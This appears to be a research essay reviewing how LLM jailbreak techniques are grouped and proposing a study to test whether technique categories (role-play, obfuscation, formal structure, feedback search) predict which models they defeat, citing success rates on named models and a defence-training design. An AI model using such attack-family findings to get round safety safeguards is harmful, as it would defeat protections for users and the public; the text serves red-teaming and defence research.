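*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides an early and very large grouping of tactics by wording. The researchers collected about 16,850 harmful prompts that ordinary users had typed into chatbots. They read about 200 of them and named 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 search the whole collection for these and new ones. GPT-4 listed 105,438 tactics with short definitions. Merging those with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters.

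That number depends on how similar two definitions had to be before the researchers merged them, and on which prompts they collected. The prompts came from two sets of chat logs, which gave 2,526 and 3,903 clusters separately. If the sets had nothing in common, they would have given 6,429 together, so only about 740 clusters seem to occur in both. A third set of logs would probably have added many more.

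*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) derived features from 1,000 jailbreaks that language models had written using tactics from 500 WildTeaming clusters. A language model proposed features by comparing each jailbreak with five others, and the researchers kept the features that best helped a second model predict the jailbreaks' text. New attacks written with 20 of these features succeeded about as often as attacks written with the 500 clusters. On GPT-4o, the success rates were 71.1 percent with the features and 69.2 percent with the clusters, and on Llama 3.1 8B both were 44.7 percent. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the clusters were better at producing several different successful attacks for the same request.

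Both studies judged their groups by how well they helped in writing new attacks. Neither result shows that attacks with the same feature defeat the same models. Bravansky and colleagues did use some outcome data in one variant, which took features only from jailbreaks that Llama hadn't refused. This raised the success rate on Llama from 44.7 to 47.8 percent.

Grouping jailbreaks by wording helps predict which new attacks a text classifier will recognise. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a detector several times, each time leaving out every example of one type of jailbreak. Detection fell most for ethical appeals, the type whose meaning was least like that of the others. Because the study tested detection, this result doesn't show whether the groups also predict which attacks will succeed.

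Helm and colleagues compared wording with behaviour directly, but for harm categories, not techniques. The distance between two categories in wording correlated at 0.649 with the distance between the maps of models they produced, so wording accounted for about 42 percent of the variation in behaviour. Behaviour here means what the models wrote, not whether the attacks succeeded.

Evidence from activations is less clear. *TERM* (2026) plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it began to answer jailbreaks from several families. The families were spread over several regions and overlapped with harmless prompts, and the layout changed when a different set of harmless prompts was used for comparison. The paper treats the plots as illustrations rather than measurements of how separate the families are.

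### Jailbreak Foundry's two axes

Grouping attacks by the models they defeat requires a table of results for many attacks on many models. *Jailbreak Foundry* provides one covering 30 attacks and ten models. It uses AI agents to turn published papers into working attacks, then runs them all with the same benchmark and judge.

Each attack has two labels, one for how it searches for a prompt and one for how the prompt carries the request. A single-pass attack writes one prompt. A sampling attack generates several independent versions, a stateful attack adapts using its own records, and a feedback attack adapts using the target's replies. The carrier can be a context such as a story or role, obfuscated text that the model must reconstruct, a formal structure such as code, a rephrasing in ordinary language, or a mixture of these. The table shows how many of the 30 attacks have each pair of labels.

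| Carrier | Single-pass | Sampling | Stateful | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Obfuscation | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Formal structure | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rephrasing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Search and carrier are separate ideas, but their effects are hard to tell apart in this set of attacks. Eight of the 20 combinations contain no attacks. All the formal attacks are single-pass, and five of the six feedback attacks use a context, so a model that seems weak to feedback attacks could instead be weak to stories and roles.

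A single attack method can also make a model appear weak to a whole category of attacks. On GPT-5.1, sampling attacks succeeded 50.9 percent of the time on average and feedback attacks 26.8 percent. But two of the five sampling attacks are variants of one method, JAIL-CON, and succeeded 90 and 94 percent of the time. The other three averaged about 24 percent. The same two variants raise the average for obfuscation attacks from about 11 percent to 26 percent.

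The formal attacks look more like a real category. The three come from different papers and had an average success rate of 65.2 percent on GPT-5.1, compared with about 26 percent for the other 27 attacks. One of the three succeeded 78 percent of the time, so the other two must have averaged about 59 percent. On GPT-OSS-120B, the formal attacks averaged 2.1 percent and the others about 10 percent. A general difference in safety can't easily explain why the formal attacks did better than the rest on one model and worse on the other. But the paper singled out these two models because they contrast so sharply, and ten models are too few for a reliable factor analysis.

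### Why derived categories aren't automatically better

An algorithm that groups attacks by their results will find the strongest pattern in the sample, even if that pattern arose by chance. In the HarmBench data that Stewart and colleagues analysed, dimensions derived without labels predicted held-out responses worse than the benchmark's own categories did, probably because deriving them required estimating many more quantities from only 81 language models.

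Estimates for single items can be even less stable. In the split-half test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the best AdvBench items kept only 28 percent of their discrimination (68 percent with priors), even less than for HarmBench. Groups that depend on a few such items could change completely with a different sample of models.

Derived groups are also hard to apply to a new attack. An annotator can assign a label such as "formal structure" before anyone has run the attack, but to place the attack on a factor estimated only from results, someone first has to try it on several models.

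Researchers usually name derived factors after seeing which attacks they group together, which makes it easy to find a plausible story for any group. They could test a name by writing a definition and having annotators who haven't seen the results use it to sort new attacks. If attacks sorted into the same group then defeat the same models, the name describes something more general than the original sample.

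### Choosing models and attacks

A study that could settle the matter would need many unrelated models. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer well between models with similar internal representations, so a study with many close relatives could mistake a family's habits for a category of weakness. If $n$ models come from lineages with $k$ members each, and members of a lineage have a correlation of $\rho$, they provide roughly as much information as

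$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

unrelated models. If we treat each provider as a lineage and assume $\rho = 0.6$, the 82 models from 24 providers that Helm and colleagues tested are worth about 33. A hundred models from 50 lineages would be worth about 60.

Most of the models should also be vulnerable to some attacks but not others. Very robust models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Timm and colleagues' tests, would add little information about categories. The team could screen models using attacks that aren't in the main study. If the categories disappeared when the analysis included only one model from each lineage, that would be evidence against them.

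Each category needs at least three attacks to estimate the loadings. Two attacks give only one correlation, which can't determine two loadings. With three, the first loading is

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}},$$

and the other two follow in the same way. Two more attacks per category, kept aside for later, would test whether the category extends beyond the ones used to define it. Six categories would then need 30 attacks.

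The attacks should come from different people who did not share text. Otherwise, one method may be mistaken for a whole category, as JAIL-CON nearly was. The team should run each attack with several settings chosen in advance, since Maple and colleagues showed how much settings can change a success rate. The prompts also have to be the same for every model. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, leaves out attacks found by automated search because their prompts depend on the model used to find them. An attack that writes a new prompt for each target gives each model a different test, so the team should study such attacks separately.

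Annotators would assign the categories before anyone runs the attacks. If attacks in a category then correlate no more strongly with each other than with attacks outside it, the category fails the test.

### Separating technique from topic, judge and ability

The team should apply every attack to the same requests, so that the effect of the attack can be separated from the effect of the request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a published set of attack prompts in which nearly everything except the suffix was the same, including the harmful request. A detector could have done well on that set by recognising the request. The researchers therefore combined the attack with 850 different requests and also tested the requests without the suffix. A category study could use 60 requests, ten from each of six areas of harm. With 30 attacks and 100 models, trying each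 combination once would produce 180,000 responses.

At least two different kinds of judge should score every response, and people should score a random sample from each attack, because a judge's errors can depend on the topic as well as the technique. The automated judge that Timm and colleagues used missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11 percent in cyber. If a study used that judge and tested role-play mainly on biology and encoding mainly on cyber, role-play would look less effective than it was. Every attack should also get the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing how many tries each attack got.

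Testing each technique in every area of harm, and scoring the results with every judge, keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of a topic or a scoring rule for a weakness to a technique. A category that appears with only one judge, or in only one area of harm, would fail this part of the study.

The study also needs harmless tasks in the same disguises. Researchers already know how to make them, since WildTeaming's training data includes harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Suppose a model carries out 40 percent of harmless tasks written in a cipher and gives harmful answers to 20 percent of harmful requests in the same cipher. If both kinds of task are equally hard to decode, the model gives harmful answers to about half the harmful requests it can decode.

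Judges should count refusals of disguised harmless tasks separately from failed attempts, because the disguise itself may trigger a refusal. Without the harmless tasks, researchers could mistake poor decoding for resistance to encoding attacks. If the success rates of different encoding attacks no longer correlate after adjusting for ability, the category reflected models' ability rather than their tendency to comply with harmful requests.

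### Predicting new attacks on new models

Before collecting results, the team should publish the factor models it will compare, so that it can't try many groupings and report only the one that looks best. One factor model would have a single factor for general weakness to jailbreaks, and another would add factors for the technique categories. Others would replace those categories with search methods, areas of harm or randomly shuffled labels. If the shuffled labels or the search methods predict results as well as the technique categories do, the technique categories have added nothing.

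The main test would use the two attacks set aside from each category and whole model lineages left out of the fitting. For each of these models, the team would predict the success of a held-out role-play attack, first from the 15 fitted attacks in the other five categories and then from those plus the three fitted role-play attacks. Suppose any two attacks in the same category correlate at 0.64. The table shows how much of the variation in the held-out attack's success each prediction could explain with a very large sample.

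| Correlation across categories | Other categories only | With the three role-play attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 25% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 57% | 60% |

In the first row, a model's results on role-play attacks provide a lot of information that its other results don't. In the second, they add only about 3 percentage points, so the category may be real but has little practical value. The team could decide in advance to call a category useful only if the gain is at least 10 points. A gain close to zero would mean that the category fit only the original attacks or models.

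Categories that pass should also pass within different groups of models. The team would repeat the analysis for weaker and stronger models, for models with and without extended reasoning, and for different developers where there are enough lineages. An average over all models could hide that a score measures decoding in one group and refusal in another. If an attack loads on different factors in different groups, researchers can't use its category to compare those groups, though the category might still be valid within one of them.

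### Training a defence on part of a category

Even a category that predicts well may contain attacks that work for different reasons. To look for a shared cause, the team could train a defence on some attacks in a category and test it on the others.

High protection against the other jailbreaks doesn't by itself show that protection spread from the ones used in training. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects some of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words, and changes how strongly they act. It rejected 98.3 percent of attacks on average when trained only on jailbreaks written by people, and 96.4 percent when trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks.

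The team would therefore train one copy of each model on role-play attacks, one on encoding attacks and one on plain harmful requests, using the same number of examples for each. It would then test all three copies on role-play attacks kept out of training. For example, these attacks might succeed 40 percent of the time before training, but 10 percent after role-play training, 30 percent after encoding training and 32 percent after training on plain requests. Role-play training would then have lowered the success rate by at least 20 points more than either of the others. Encoding training should likewise work best against new encoding attacks, and both results should hold in several models.

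The study also has to check how often each copy of the model refuses harmless requests. When Helm and colleagues protected models by showing them an example of a refusal, the models went from answering 73 percent of harmless requests to 41 percent, as measured by a keyword judge. The study should therefore compare copies that refuse harmless requests equally often.

If all three copies resist new role-play attacks equally well, that is evidence that role-play doesn't need a separate fix. Different kinds of attack could still exploit separate weaknesses, because the training may have strengthened a final step that all the attacks have to get past. The strongest evidence against the category would be a copy that resists the role-play attacks it was trained on but remains as vulnerable as before to new ones.
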